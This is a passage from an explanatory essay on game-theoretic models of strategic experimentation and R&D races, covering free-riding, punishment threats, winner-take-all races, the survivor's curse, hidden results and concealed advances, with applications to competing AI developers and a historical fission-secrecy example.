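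Suppose the belief lies between the team's cut-off and the one-player cut-off, and every developer experiments on the understanding that if anyone slackens, all will stop. The threat is credible because no developer would want to experiment alone at such beliefs, so once the others have stopped, stopping is its best response. A developer therefore can't slacken and free-ride on the others' experiments. It can either pay for its own experiments and learn from everyone's, or have no experiments to learn from. A team would face the same choice, so the developer will experiment for as long as a team would want it to.

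The punishment need not last for ever. In the equilibria that Hörner and colleagues construct, punished players experiment only when they are very optimistic, and a public lottery determines when the punishment ends.

How much the threat achieves depends on what happens after good news. If a success raises the belief above the one-player cut-off, a developer that has slackened can profit from the success by working alone, even if the others refuse to help. In the running example, two developers can sustain work down to a belief of 0.041. At that point, one success raises the belief to 0.18 and is worth the following to a developer:

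- If it has kept working, its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 a year. The two developers together have a 23% chance of a success per year, so this prospect is worth 0.50 today.
- If it has slackened, its expected payoff rises only to 1.17, which it can earn without help. Its rival's work alone gives a 12% chance of a success, so the prospect is worth 0.20.

Slackening therefore costs the developer 0.30, exactly what a year of experimentation costs it. At any lower belief, it would slacken despite the threat.

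The following table compares stopping points in the running example, calculated from the formulas of Keller and Rady and of Hörner and colleagues. The "missed" columns give the share of feasible projects that developers would abandon, starting from a belief of 0.5.

| Arrangement | Stopping belief, two developers | Missed | Stopping belief, five developers | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each working alone | 0.050 | 1 in 19 | 0.050 | 1 in 19 |
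| Self-interested, no threats | 0.048 | 1 in 20 | 0.046 | 1 in 21 |
| Self-interested, with threats | 0.041 | 1 in 23 | 0.016 | 1 in 62 |
| Cooperating as a team | 0.031 | 1 in 31 | 0.015 | 1 in 67 |

Five developers using threats come close to what a team would achieve. A larger group has more to lose if everyone stops, and it can keep experimenting when the belief is so low that even a success would leave a punished developer with poor prospects. With eight or more developers, a success at the team's cut-off would leave the belief below 0.050, which is too low for anyone to work alone. The threat therefore remains credible even after a success, and the developers experiment exactly as much as a team would.

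Threats have less effect when players are less patient. Hörner and colleagues give an example with five players in which successes are again five times as frequent on a feasible project, but the players discount the future more heavily. A lone player stops at 0.455, and players in the symmetric equilibrium stop at 0.450. Threats lower the stopping point to 0.399, still far from the team's 0.270.

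Threats always work fully when at least some of the evidence arrives as a continuous noisy stream, as in Bolton and Harris's model. Over a short period, the cost of working is proportional to the length of the period, while the typical movement in the belief due to noise is proportional to the square root of that length. If the period is a hundred times shorter, the cost falls to a hundredth, but the typical movement in the belief falls only to a tenth.

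Near the stopping point, a small rise in the belief is valuable because work continues, while a small fall does little harm because everyone can stop. A developer that slackens saves much less than this chance of good news is worth. Each piece of good news is also too small to lift the belief above the one-player cut-off, so the others can still carry out their threat. Hörner and colleagues expect threats to work fully when the news consists of costly breakdowns as well.

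They conclude that the inefficiency in these models comes largely from assuming that players ignore the past. That is right when results are noisy or weakly informative, and it makes free-riding look less inevitable than the earlier models suggest. But besides the best equilibrium there are much worse ones, including some in which players do no better than they would alone. Subjects in Hoelzemann and Klein's laboratory test, which used conclusive breakthroughs, did not play the best equilibrium available to them.

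### What the threat requires of real developers

Developers can punish slackening only if they can see it. Outsiders can see an AI company's releases, but they usually can't see how many researchers and chips it has assigned to a doubtful line of research. A rival that has tried hard and had no luck therefore looks the same as one that has waited for others to try. Punishment also has to come quickly. If companies set research budgets once a year, one that slackens can free-ride for a year before anyone responds.

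Developers also need to agree on how promising the project is. In the running example, an optimist who starts with a belief of 0.8 reaches the cut-off about seven developer-years of silence later than a sceptic who starts with 0.2. When the sceptic stops, the optimist can't easily tell whether the sceptic has lost hope or is free-riding. If the optimist stops in retaliation, it abandons a project it still thinks is worth pursuing.

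Finally, the threat to stop has to be believable, and it is most believable for a project that no developer would pursue alone. A developer that expects an enormous prize has a very low one-player cut-off, so its rivals have little reason to think it would stop to punish them. However, such a developer also has little reason to free-ride.

These conditions are easier to meet in a research joint venture, Keller and Rady's opening example, because the partners can report their spending and results to one another. Competing AI companies are less able to use such threats. A company that stops work to punish a rival also risks letting that rival, or a third company, reach the market first.

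## When only the first to succeed is paid

In the models so far, a rival's success takes nothing away from the other developers, so a developer that waits loses only time. But a developer has a reason to hurry if it expects whoever succeeds first to capture most of the market. How strong that reason is depends on the follower's share, the fraction of the first developer's reward that a later developer can still earn.

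### What a late success is worth

Suppose two developers give a project a 0.5 chance of being feasible. A try costs 10 and, if the project is feasible, succeeds half the time. The first success earns 100. After that, the other developer can pay 10 to copy it and earn 100β, where β is the follower's share. If both succeed at the same moment, each gets the average of the two rewards, 50 + 50β. One developer will try now, and only once. The other must decide whether to try at the same time or wait for the rival's result.

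If it tries now, there are four possible outcomes:

- It alone succeeds (probability 0.125) and earns 100.
- Both succeed (0.125), and it earns 50 + 50β.
- The rival alone succeeds (0.125). The developer copies the result and gains 100β − 10.
- Neither succeeds (0.625), and it earns nothing. Its belief falls to 0.2, so another try would have a 10% chance of earning 100. That is worth exactly the 10 it would cost, so trying again adds nothing.

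Weighting the outcomes by their probabilities and subtracting the cost of the try gives

12.5 + (6.25 + 6.25β) + (12.5β − 1.25) − 10 = 7.5 + 18.75β

If the developer waits, the rival succeeds with probability 0.25. Copying then gains 100β − 10, which contributes 25β − 2.5 to the value of waiting. With probability 0.75 the rival fails, and the developer's belief falls to one third. Trying then has a one-in-six chance of earning 100, so it is worth 6.67 after its cost and contributes 5. Waiting is therefore worth 2.5 + 25β.

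These formulas hold when β is above 0.1. Below that, copying costs more than it earns.

| Follower's share (β) | Value of trying now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.75 | 5.00 |
| 0.25 | 12.19 | 8.75 |
| 0.50 | 16.88 | 15.00 |
| 0.80 | 22.50 | 22.50 |
| 1 | 26.25 | 27.50 |

Waiting is better only if the follower's share, β, exceeds 0.8. If the rival fails, waiting and trying now are worth the same, because the developer makes the same try either way. If the rival succeeds, the developer's own try is equally likely to have succeeded or failed. A success earns it 50 − 50β more than copying would have, and a failure wastes 10. The gain exceeds the loss when β is below 0.8.

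In the model of Keller and colleagues, waiting is so attractive because the follower's share is in effect 1 and copying is free. Here, losing a little over a fifth of the reward by coming second is enough to make waiting unattractive. This threshold depends on the other assumptions. If copying cost nothing, waiting would be better whenever β exceeded 0.6. If the rival could try again after a failure, waiting would be riskier and the threshold would be higher.

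Few markets are at either extreme. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses a parameter for how much the commercial prize depends on arriving early. Intermediate values describe a market in which customers can switch to an AI model released later. A laboratory one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one third if all three are level. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states deciding whether to pursue superintelligence. In its model, a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller or when there is moderate doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

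### A race between equally informed firms

Now suppose that the follower's share is zero and that the firms learn as they go. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) introduced races of this kind, in which firms do not know how quickly research will succeed. *Startups and Upstarts* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) sets out a simple two-firm version. Each firm pays c a year while it works on the project. Breakthroughs arrive as in the basic model, but the first one ends the race and earns the winner m a year in profit for ever, worth m/r today. The loser gets nothing, and a firm that quits cannot return.

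At a belief p, a year's work brings an expected gain of pλm/r. A firm should continue while this exceeds c and stop when the two are equal, so the cut-off belief is

p∗ = rc / (λm)

With λ and r as in the running example, c = 1 and m = 2, the prize is worth 20 and the cut-off is 0.1. The cut-off does not depend on the number of rivals, because the chance that a rival takes the prize tomorrow does not change what another day's work is worth today.

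In a winner-take-all race, a firm cannot use its rival's success, so it has no reason to hold back. Two firms that start with a belief of 0.5 both work at full effort, grow pessimistic together and quit after 2.2 years without a breakthrough. In the basic model, the same decline in belief took 17 years because of free-riding.

Having a rival now also makes a firm worse off, whereas in the basic model a second developer made the first one better off. By Awaya and Krishna's formulas, a lone firm in this example expects an average profit of 0.52 a year after costs, while each of two competing firms expects 0.27.

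Firms in this race are either in or out. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, let them choose how much to invest. The firms invest less as they grow more pessimistic, and may leave the race. At any given belief, firms tend to invest more when they have more competitors, whereas free-riders would invest less. But more firms also generate bad news faster. Five firms at full effort would reach a belief of 0.1 in under a year. Investment can therefore start higher in a crowded race than in a small one and fall sooner.

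Choi was mainly interested in what happens to a firm when a rival succeeds at an intermediate stage. That success puts the rival ahead, which reduces the firm's chance of winning. But the firm may also think, as Choi puts it, "If you can do that, why not me?", because the success can be a sign that the project is easier than the firm had feared.

To compare the two effects, suppose that winning takes two successive breakthroughs, that both firms make them at the same rate, and that the first breakthrough proves the whole project feasible. If both firms carry on until one wins, each starts with a chance of winning equal to half the probability it assigns to the project being feasible. Once the rival makes the first breakthrough, the other firm must make two before the rival makes its second, which has a probability of one in four. The rival's success therefore raises the other firm's chance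 of winning from 10% to 25% if its initial belief was 0.2, but lowers it from 40% to 25% if its belief was 0.8. The same announcement should encourage a firm that doubted the project was feasible and discourage one that was already confident.

### The survivor's curse

Firms in a real race begin with different evidence. In *Competitive experimentation with private information*, Moscarini and Squintani (2010) model two firms that each have a private signal about how promising the project is. Each firm can see whether its rival is still in the race, but not its rival's signal. In the equilibria they study, a firm with a better signal stays longer, so its rival can learn about that signal from how long it stays.

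Suppose a firm's own signal and the lack of a breakthrough so far would put its belief that the project is feasible at 0.08, below the cut-off of 0.1. But its rival is still working. A rival with a poor signal would have left by now, so the rival's signal must be neutral or strong. If firms receive neutral or strong signals for 90% of feasible projects and 50% of infeasible ones, the rival's presence raises the firm's belief to about 0.135, and the firm keeps working.

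If the rival then quits, the firm learns that the rival's signal was only neutral, which is no evidence either way. The firm's belief drops to 0.08 and it quits at once. With two firms at work, the belief takes about three months to fall from 0.1 to 0.08, so the firm has stayed about three months longer than it would have if it had known the rival's signal. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse, in which each firm relies on the other's confidence and one learns too late that this confidence was weaker than it seemed.

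The curse occurs only if the rival leaves shortly before the firm planned to leave. If the rival leaves much earlier, the firm carries on, and the rival may regret quitting too soon. A firm's decision to enter is informative too. In the model, a firm with a middling signal stays in the race only if it sees its rival join.

If all signals were public, firms with different costs would almost never quit together, because the less efficient one would reach its break-even point first. Moscarini and Squintani therefore propose near-simultaneous exit by dissimilar firms as a test for private information. They mention the "fifth generation" computer projects of the 1980s, in which teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and continental Europe pursued massively parallel hardware and gave it up in the early 1990s. The example is weak evidence for the curse, since everyone could see that the few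 machines the teams built did not sell. But the model gives a good reason not to treat such exits as independent evidence against a line of research, because when several developers drop it at about the same time, most of them may be reacting to one developer's evidence.

Private information can also lead to too little research. In an earlier draft, Moscarini and Squintani (2007) compared the race with a team that pools its signals, runs both projects in parallel and stops them together. When the two firms' signals are close, the survivor's curse keeps both working longer than the team would. When the signals are far apart, the pessimistic firm leaves early, and the optimistic one continues alone at half the team's speed. If delay is costly enough, the second problem outweighs the first, and the firms do less research on average than the team would.

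### When knowing more is a handicap

Awaya and Krishna show that a firm with better information about a project can do worse in the race than a poorly informed rival. They study an established firm and a start-up with the same costs, research ability and prize for winning. Before the race, each receives a private signal, good or bad, about whether the project is feasible, and the established firm's signal is more accurate. Each firm sees immediately if the other quits.

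In the running example, suppose that the established firm's signal is right 80% of the time and the start-up's 70%. Both firms start with a belief of 0.5, which a bad signal lowers to 0.2 for the established firm and 0.3 for the start-up. The following table, calculated from Awaya and Krishna's formulas, shows how long each firm works if neither has a breakthrough. The last column shows the working times that would maximise their joint profit if they pooled their signals.

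| Established firm's signal | Start-up's signal | Established firm quits after | Start-up quits after | Best joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad | 0.8 years | 0.8 years | never start |
| Bad | Good | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | both work 1.7 years |
| Good | Bad | 2.7 years | 2.7 years | both work 2.7 years |
| Good | Good | 4.4 years | 4.4 years | both work 4.4 years |

An established firm with a bad signal reaches the cut-off of 0.1 after 0.8 years and leaves. It could stay to learn the start-up's signal, but a start-up with a bad signal would not reveal it by quitting until 2.7 years. Even if the start-up's signal then turned out good, the two signals together would have justified working for only 1.7 years. The news would come too late to be useful, so the established firm relies on its own signal.

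The start-up is in a better position to learn. Even if its signal was bad, the project still looks worthwhile to it after 0.8 years, so it loses nothing by staying until then to see what the established firm does. If the established firm leaves, a start-up with a bad signal follows immediately, while one with a good signal continues alone for another 1.7 years. In all other cases, the two firms work for the same length of time.

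If the project is feasible, the start-up therefore wins 48% of the time, the established firm wins 44%, and neither succeeds in the remaining 8%. The start-up's expected profit is about 3% higher. The gap is small with these numbers, but it favors the firm with the worse signal. Awaya and Krishna prove that when the established firm's signal is much better than the start-up's, this is the only equilibrium outcome. When the signals are nearly equal, there is also an equilibrium with the roles reversed.

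The established firm would not gain by knowing less, because each firm's profit rises with the accuracy of its own signal. Awaya and Krishna warn against replacing experienced researchers with novices in the hope of becoming the upstart. The established firm's problem is that it has little to learn by waiting, since its rival's signal is poor, while the rival can learn a lot by waiting to see what the established firm does.

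To check this explanation, they also study a race in which neither firm can see the other quit. The start-up can't learn from the established firm in this race, and the result disappears. The better-informed firm quits soonest after a bad signal, stays longest after a good one, and earns more than its rival. The handicap therefore depends on withdrawals being visible. They often are in the drug industry, where companies must register their trials. An AI developer can usually drop a line of research without telling anyone, so the established firm's advantage is more likely to survive there.

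The firms depart from the best joint plan in two ways. If both signals are bad, the combined belief is just under 0.1 and nobody should start, but each firm works for 0.8 years before it finds out. If only the start-up's signal is good, the firms do the right amount of research in total, 3.3 developer-years, but take 2.5 years instead of 1.7 because one of them leaves early. The firms succeed in 92% of feasible projects when they race and 89% under the joint plan, but the extra successes cost them more than they bring in.

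The model also implies that a start-up may look overconfident when it carries on after a more expert company has given up, yet be reasoning correctly from its own evidence and what it learned from that company's exit. An observer who sees only the exit cannot tell whether the start-up is reasoning correctly or being wishful.

### Whether rivalry brings more research or less

Although free-riding leads to too little research, a prize for the first success can lead to too much. *Distributional Competition* (2026) attributes the excess to firms counting the whole prize as a gain, even if a rival would have won it soon afterwards, whereas a planner counts only how much earlier the discovery comes. In the race above, beating a rival by one month is worth 20 to the winner but, at a discount rate of 10% a year, less than 0.2 to the two firms together.

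The one-step example shows the waste. With a follower's share of zero, two developers that both try at once expect 8.75 each, or 17.5 together. If one tried only after seeing the other fail, they would expect 20 together, because they would avoid the cost of a second try whenever the first succeeded. But the one that waited would expect only 5 of the 20, less than the 8.75 from trying at once, so it prefers not to wait.

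Some races avoid this waste. When Awaya and Krishna's two firms start with the same information, they do what would maximise their joint profit. In that model, a breakthrough stops all spending immediately, so working in parallel brings the answer forward without duplicating any work. In the one-step example, by contrast, each developer commits its 10 before it sees the other's result. A large AI training run is closer to the one-step example, since the developer must reserve the chips and pay for much of the work in advance.

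The size of the prize can also affect whether firms experiment too much or too little. *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) studies a two-stage race in which firms are unsure whether the project is viable. For relatively low-value products, the firms stop at the socially efficient belief but may experiment too much before reaching it. For relatively high-value products, they may experiment less and stop too early.

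"Too much" research here usually means more than would maximize the firms' combined profit. Moscarini and Squintani cite a 1977 estimate by Mansfield and colleagues that the social return on innovations may be twice the innovator's own return. If customers and later researchers gain that much, research that lowers the firms' combined profit could still be worth doing.

Rivalry can also reduce research. *Multiplayer Bandit Learning, from Competition to Cooperation* (Brânzei and Peres, 2019) studies two players who repeatedly choose between a safe option and a risky one. Each player sees which option the other chooses, but not what the other earns. A player's payoff is its own reward plus the other's reward multiplied by a cooperation parameter. At 1, each player wants to maximize their combined reward; at 0, it cares only about its own reward; and at −1, it cares only about how much more it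 earns than the other.

For example, suppose that the risky option either pays 1 every round or never pays, with equal probability, so one try reveals which. The safe option pays 1 with a known probability s each round, and players value each round at 90% of the one before. A player alone who tries the risky option gives up s − 0.5 on average in the current round and has an even chance of gaining an average of 1 − s in every later round. The try is worthwhile if s is below 0.91.

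Two players who care only about the difference between them are more cautious. Brânzei and Peres's general bounds imply that in this example neither will try the risky option if s is above 0.72, and that both will try it at once if s is below 0.61. In their proof, the rival keeps to the safe option until the other player explores, stays there for one more round, and from then on copies the other player's previous move. The copier gets everything the explorer gets, one round late, without having to make the first uncertain try. When s is high, the explorer's short lead does not justify making that try.

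If the players could also see each other's rewards, they would explore even less. Exploring would then give a player no information that rivals lacked, so competing players would choose whichever option looked better at the moment. In the example, they would try the risky option only if s were below 0.5. Players on the same team, however, explore even at some values of s at which a lone player would not.

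These results seem to conflict with the models of excessive racing because the two describe different kinds of rivalry. In a winner-take-all race, the first success earns a prize that nobody can copy. In Brânzei and Peres's model, a discovery remains open to both players, and each cares about its lead over the other. A discovery that the rival can soon use does little for the explorer's relative standing, yet the explorer alone bears the cost of making it.

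The one-step example can show both. Suppose that the two developers care only about the difference between their earnings and that neither has tried yet. A try costs 10 and has a 25% chance of success. If it succeeds and the rival pays 10 to copy it, the first developer ends up ahead by 110 − 100β, before counting the cost of its own try. A quarter of that lead exceeds 10 only if β, the follower's share, is below 0.7. Above 0.7 neither developer tries, although a developer with no rival would pay 10 for an expected return of 25. Developers that care most about staying ahead will therefore race for a discovery they can keep to themselves, but may not pursue one that rivals could quickly copy.

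## What can be learned when results are hidden

In most of the models so far, everyone sees a success when it happens. If developers can hide results, what a developer can infer from a rival's silence depends on which of the rival's effort, successes and failures it would normally see.

### Effort, success and failure

Suppose that successes are public but effort is hidden. In the running example, a year of silence from a rival that is certainly at work lowers the belief from 0.5 to 0.38. If there is an even chance that the rival is at work, the same silence lowers the belief only to 0.45, and it also lowers the probability that the rival is at work from 0.5 to 0.45.

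Hidden effort also makes free-riding easier. *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) cites a model by Bonatti and Hörner in which team members see one another's results but not one another's effort. The members work less and put work off, and better monitoring does not necessarily help.

If effort is visible and successes are hidden, an observer learns nothing from a rival's silence, because a successful rival would be silent too. The observer has to watch whether the rival keeps working. If successes are public and failures are hidden, a silent rival may still be searching, or it may have found that the method doesn't work and moved on. And if a rival can hide an advance that brings it closer to success, it may be ahead even though it is silent.

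### When rivals see effort but not results

Renault and colleagues study two players who take turns either trying a project once, at cost c, or taking a safe option that pays nothing. A try at a feasible project succeeds with probability λ and pays m, while a try at an infeasible one never pays. Each player sees whether the other tried, but not the result.

One success proves that the project is feasible, so a successful player never stops trying. A player that stops therefore reveals that all its tries have failed. Continuing reveals much less, because the player may have succeeded, may think the project is worth another try, or may be bluffing.

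Player A bluffs about having succeeded so that it can learn from player B's attempts. If B believes the bluff, B will start trying too. Bolton and Harris's encouragement effect depends on a real success, but when results are hidden, a pretended success can also bring others back to the project.

Renault and colleagues use a small example to show why hiding results leads to more experimentation. Suppose that with public results, players A and B would make one try and stop if it failed. If they follow the same plan when results are hidden, B will take a second try by A as proof that the first one succeeded, and will try again too. A therefore has a reason to try again even after a failure, because it gets two tries for the cost of one. A will deviate from the plan whenever two tries are worth that cost.

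The belief at which A would break even on such a bluff is the encouragement cut-off, p̂. It solves

(1 − δ)(c − p̂λm) = δp̂g[λ + δ(1 − λ)λ]

Here δ is the discount factor, the value now of a payoff of 1 in the next period, and g = λm − c is the average profit per try on a feasible project. The left side is the expected loss on A's own try, multiplied by 1 − δ to put this one-off loss in the same units as a permanent income. The right side is the value of learning that the project is feasible, multiplied by the chance that A learns it. A learns it if its own try succeeds, or, a period later, if its own try fails and B's succeeds.

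In an example with c = 1, λ = 0.2, m = 10, δ = 0.9 and a starting belief of 0.5, each failed try multiplies the odds by 0.8. With public results, the players stop after five failures, when the belief has fallen to 0.247, below the one-player cut-off of 0.263. A team would make seven tries, ending with a belief of 0.173, just under its cut-off of 0.176. The encouragement cut-off is 0.196.

Renault and colleagues prove that players try an infeasible project at least as many times when results are hidden as when they are public, but that the players eventually stop. Each player may at first attribute its rival's persistence to success and its own failures to bad luck. But if the rival would continue whether or not it had succeeded, its persistence is no evidence of success, and the player's own failures then gradually lower its belief that the project is feasible.

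The paper gives tighter limits for equilibria in which players never randomise and always take stopping as a sign of failure. If a team would make N tries, the players make at least N − 2 and at most 2N. In the example, these limits are 5 and 14, but the belief must also end below the encouragement cut-off, which raises the minimum to 7.

With these numbers, however, no such equilibrium exists. Suppose that both players know of five failures and that A makes a further try, which also fails. If A plans to stop at this point, B would take another try as proof of success, so A would gain by bluffing. If A plans to continue, B would learn nothing from another try and would not respond, so A would do better to stop. A therefore has to bluff at random some of the time, and B has to respond some of the time. In this example, the theorems guarantee only at least five tries and some chance of seven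 or more.

Equilibria without randomising do exist for some less patient players. With δ = 0.5, a starting belief of 0.7 and the other numbers unchanged, the players make five tries if results are public, and a team would make six. If results are hidden, in one equilibrium they make ten, five each, before either learns what the other found. By the paper's formulas, their average payoffs are then 0.405 and 0.407 a period, compared with 0.409 and 0.418 if they make five tries in a row with public results. Hiding the results doubles the number of tries but leaves both players slightly worse off, because they keep trying after failures that would have persuaded them to stop had the results been public.

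An outside observer learns more when a rival abandons a doubtful method than when it continues. A company that keeps spending on the method may have good results, but it would also keep spending for a while without them.

### When players can talk

The players in that game lose nothing when the other succeeds, so they could tell each other their results. Heidhues, Rady and Strack study almost the same game but let the players exchange messages that don't directly affect payoffs and can't be verified. A player that has succeeded has no reason to deny it, and one that falsely claims a success loses a source of information, because the other player will then try at every turn and no longer need to report what happens. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and the players can do at least as well as they would with public results.

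The players can do even better by reporting late. Suppose they move at the same time and start with a belief of 0.8, with δ = 0.9 and the other numbers as before. A team would have each of them make seven tries. If they reported every result immediately, each would know of 12 failures after six unsuccessful rounds. Its belief would then be 0.22, too low for a self-interested player to continue. If they agree to say nothing until after the seventh round, each knows only of its own six failures when that round begins, and its belief is 0.51. A try has a positive expected net return at any belief above 0.5, so neither player has a reason to skip the seventh. They then exchange results, having done as much research as a team would.

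This arrangement works only if the players start out optimistic enough. Heidhues and colleagues also describe one that works for any starting belief, provided the periods are short. In that version, if one player pauses, the other concludes that the first has succeeded. The other player then keeps trying but stops reporting, so pausing is a bad way to free-ride. Renault and colleagues reject equilibria of this kind because the players take a pause as proof of success, even though a player that had succeeded would never pause.

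Both versions depend on the players not competing for a prize. A firm in a race may prefer its competitor to keep working in the wrong direction.

### Repeating a rival's dead end

*The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) models a race between two firms that can each work on a risky line of research or a safe one. The safe line always leads to a small prize, while the risky line leads to either a large prize or a dead end. Only the first firm to succeed on a line wins its prize. Successes are public, for example because the winner takes out a patent, but firms can't see which line a rival is working on or whether it has found a dead end. A firm that finds a dead end quietly switches to the safe line and has it to itself while its rival continues on the risky one.

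A firm that has found nothing must decide what to make of its rival's silence. Suppose that the rival gets results at a rate of λ a year, whether they are good or bad, and has been silent for t years. If the risky line is good, the rival must have found nothing, which has a probability of e^(−λt). If the line is a dead end, there is a further possibility. The rival may have discovered this, moved to the safe line and found nothing there yet, which has a probability of λte^(−λt). From a starting belief p₀ that the line is good, Bayes' rule gives

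p = p₀ / [1 + (1 − p₀)λt]

With λ = 0.5 and a starting belief of 0.5, two years of silence from a rival lower the firm's belief to one third. The firm's own lack of results doesn't change its belief, because in this model a dead end takes as long to find as a success. The rival's silence lowers the belief only because the rival may have found a dead end without announcing it. If firms announced their dead ends, the rival's silence wouldn't change the belief either.

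This inference is a poor substitute for being told. After one firm finds a dead end, the other keeps working on the same line until it also finds the dead end, or until the first firm's success on the safe line reveals it. If the firms get results at rates λ₁ and λ₂, the duplicated work lasts 1/(λ₁ + λ₂) on average.

A rival's silence can also lead a firm to abandon a good line of research. In Akcigit and Liu's equilibrium, only the slower firm does this, because silence from a fast rival is more discouraging than silence from a slow one. The slower firm leaves at a fixed time T if it has seen no result by then, while the faster firm stays until it finds something. If the line is good, the chance that neither firm has succeeded by T is e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂)T), and in that case the faster firm then searches alone. If the firms shared their results, both would stay on the risky line until one of them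 found an answer.

Akcigit and Liu illustrate the two losses with figures based on a drug-industry report. The slower firm has a 2.6% chance of a result each month and the faster one 6.5%. The risky line has a one-in-six chance of being good, in which case it is worth $1.4 billion, compared with $87 million for the safe line. The slower firm leaves the risky line after 36 months. By then its estimate of the chance that the risky line is good has fallen from 17% to just under 6%, so the prize there is worth about $79 million on average, less than the $87 million on the safe line.

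The formula above gives an average of 11 months of duplicated work. In Akcigit and Liu's simulation, the average is 9.6 months for the slower firm and 11.4 for the faster one. The slower firm wastes less time because it switches to the safe line after 36 months even if it has not learned of a dead end. The faster firm wastes more because, after that date, it can no longer infer from its rival's success on the safe line that the rival found a dead end.

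| | Firms hide dead ends | Firms share dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| Research on the risky line per successful drug | 14.9 firm-years | 11 firm-years |
| Research spending per successful drug | $499 million | $382 million |

Nearly all of the loss comes from duplication rather than early switching. Only about 4% of good lines are still unresolved after 36 months, and when the slower firm gives up at that point, it is right about 94% of the time. If the net return on the safe line is $10 million, duplication costs the firms $21.9 million and early switching costs them $0.04 million, out of the $172 million they could earn by cooperating. These figures count only the firms' profits. Akcigit and Liu point out that early switching would look much more costly if the figures included the losses to consumers, who have to wait longer for the drug.

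Even if the net return on the safe line is only $1, the firms lose $19.3 million by hiding dead ends. Each firm hides them because disclosure would bring it a competitor and earn it nothing, so even the smallest advantage makes hiding the better choice. This extreme result depends heavily on there being no reward at all for disclosure.

### Paying firms to disclose failures

Akcigit and Liu consider a scheme that pays firms to report dead ends. Two competing firms deposit money with a mediator. The first to prove that the risky line is a dead end receives a fixed payment from its rival's deposit, and both then compete on the safe line.

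The payments have to meet three conditions:

- A firm that finds a dead end must do better by reporting it at once than by working alone on the safe line for a while and reporting later.
- It must also do better by reporting than by leaving the scheme and keeping the discovery secret.
- Before anyone has found anything, each firm must expect to earn at least as much inside the scheme as outside it.

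A firm that delays its report loses interest on the payment and risks having to pay its rival, so modest payments are enough to make firms report promptly. With a net return of $10 million on the safe line, the cheapest scheme pays $4.7 million to the slower firm or $1.8 million to the faster one, and recovers the whole loss of about $22 million. With a net return of $1, payments of 50 cents and 20 cents are enough.

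The scheme needs a mediator because information is hard to sell directly. A buyer can't judge what a reported failure is worth until it knows what failed, and once it knows, it has no reason to pay. The scheme also assumes that firms can prove their failures, as they might with data showing that a compound is toxic. A failed AI experiment would be harder to prove, since the trial may have been badly tuned. Akcigit and Liu do not claim that the scheme is practical, because the right payments depend on details that a real mediator would not know.

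### Hiding an advance

Firms can also hide good news when the discovery is only a step towards the final product. In *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, Kim and Poggi (2025) ask when a firm that has found a better method will keep it secret and when it will patent it and license it to its rival.

Suppose two firms, A and B, are racing to develop a product, and the first to finish wins a prize. Each spends 1 a year until the race ends. Developing the product takes an average of five years with the old method and one year with a new method, but a firm must first discover the new method, which takes two and a half years on average. Both firms start by looking for the new method, and A finds it first.

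If A licenses the method to B, they finish sooner and spend less between them. But B would learn from a patent application that A has the new method and will probably finish within a year. B would then do better to stop looking for the new method and try to finish first with the old one. This strengthens B's position in negotiating the licence fee. If A says nothing, B keeps looking for a method that A already has.

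In this example, B would have a 16.7% chance of winning if it knew about A's discovery and used the old method, and a 14.3% chance if it did not know. By keeping quiet, A therefore gains 2.4% of the prize. However, A receives no licence fee and the race lasts longer, which together cost it about 0.69 years of one firm's spending. Secrecy is worthwhile for A if the prize is worth more than 29 years of one firm's spending.

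| Prize | A's payoff if it patents and licenses | A's payoff if it keeps the method secret |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.5 | 16.3 |
| 29 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 50 | 41.5 | 42.0 |
| 100 | 83.2 | 84.9 |

A larger prize encourages secrecy because A's gain from misleading its rival grows with the prize, while the research spending that a licence would save does not. Secrecy also slows the race. After A's discovery, it takes six months on average for one of the firms to finish if A licenses the method, and just over ten if it does not.

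These calculations assume that a firm which discovers the method independently can keep using it even if its rival patents it, a right known as a prior-use defence. Without that right, a firm that kept the method secret could lose it if its rival found and patented it. Kim and Poggi find that firms hide their discoveries only if the prize is large and the defence is strong. With the numbers used here, it is an equilibrium for both firms to disclose, whatever the size of the prize, if the defence succeeds at most 75% of the time. If nobody can patent the method, A can't license it in this model, so B has to discover it independently.

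While B is still looking, it has to consider the chance that A already has the method. The longer A has been searching, the more likely it is to have found the method. But if A had found it long ago, it would probably have finished the product by now. By Kim and Poggi's formula, the probability that A has the method is 23% after one year without a product and 32% after two, and it never exceeds 40%. If the advance would soon lead to something visible, a long silence is therefore limited evidence that a rival is secretly ahead.

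### The missing fission papers

Silence can be informative when outsiders expected to hear something. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered spontaneous fission, in which a uranium nucleus splits without being hit by a neutron. According to the Linda Hall Library, Flyorov searched the physics journals in 1942 and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He wrote to Stalin that the Germans and the Anglo-Americans must both be working on a bomb and that the Soviet Union needed its own programme. A Nuclear Museum timeline also records his 1942 letters to Stalin and the physicist Igor Kurchatov.

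Flyorov's inference was reasonable because physicists had been publishing many papers on fission, and it would have been odd for them all to stop without a reason. The war could also have explained the silence, since it had moved many physicists to other work. Suppose that a secret bomb programme would make complete silence almost certain and that the war alone would produce it one time in five. The silence would then make the odds of a secret programme about five times higher. It was evidence that other countries were working on a bomb and thought it worth the effort, but it did not show that they had found a way to build one.

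Stalin had other evidence besides the letter. He began a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943 because of pressure from Soviet scientists and intelligence reports on the Anglo-American work, according to an archive's summary of a later letter by Kurchatov, who became the Soviet project's scientific director.

Researchers can avoid drawing attention to a secret project by continuing to publish. Akcigit and Liu recount that the mathematician Andrew Wiles, who worked in secret on Fermat's Last Theorem for eight years, published one of his old papers every six months so that his colleagues would not guess what he was doing.

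## Accidents, and seeing a rival stop

In the models so far, developers learn from successes or from the lack of them. They can also learn from harm. When a new technology may be dangerous, an accident at one company gives all of them evidence about the danger, and so does a long period without one. A developer that fears an accident may want to slow down but be willing to do so only if its rivals do too.

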